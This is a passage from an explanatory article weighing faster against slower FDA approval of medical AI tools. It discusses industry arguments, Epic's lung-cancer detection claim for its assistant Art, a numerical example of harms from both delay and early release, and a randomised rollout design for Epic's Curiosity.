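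Supporters of faster approval argue that patients also suffer when a useful tool arrives late. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. Innolitics argues that a study before approval tests one version on one population and can cost enough to bankrupt a company, while monitoring after release catches failures that nobody could have predicted. It wants the FDA to require less evidence before release and more afterwards, which the agency is considering. Both the Chamber's members and Innolitics's clients would benefit from faster approval.

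Delaying the use of an AI tool could mean that some cancers are found later. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that its AI assistant, Art, had reviewed routine chest X-ray reports at an Ohio hospital and contributed to the earlier detection of more than 100 lung cancers. If so, some of those patients may live longer because the hospital didn't wait. But finding a cancer earlier doesn't always prolong life, and Epic's figure doesn't include the people who had unnecessary scans.

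Releasing a tool too early can cause deaths, just as delaying it can. Suppose a tool would reach 10 million people. If it would prevent one death a year for every 20,000 patients, a year's delay would result in 500 preventable deaths. If it would instead cause one death a year for every 20,000 patients by falsely reassuring people, releasing it a year early would cause 500 deaths. Before a trial, nobody knows which is true. The case for speed is therefore strongest for tools whose errors are easy to detect and reverse, such as a prompt to repeat a blood test. It is weakest for tools used to withhold care, because a patient who never gets an investigation may not appear in any error report.

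Epic is unlikely to introduce Curiosity at every hospital on the same day, so some will probably have to wait anyway. If it chose at random which of the willing hospitals started first, researchers could compare patients at those hospitals with patients at the hospitals still waiting.
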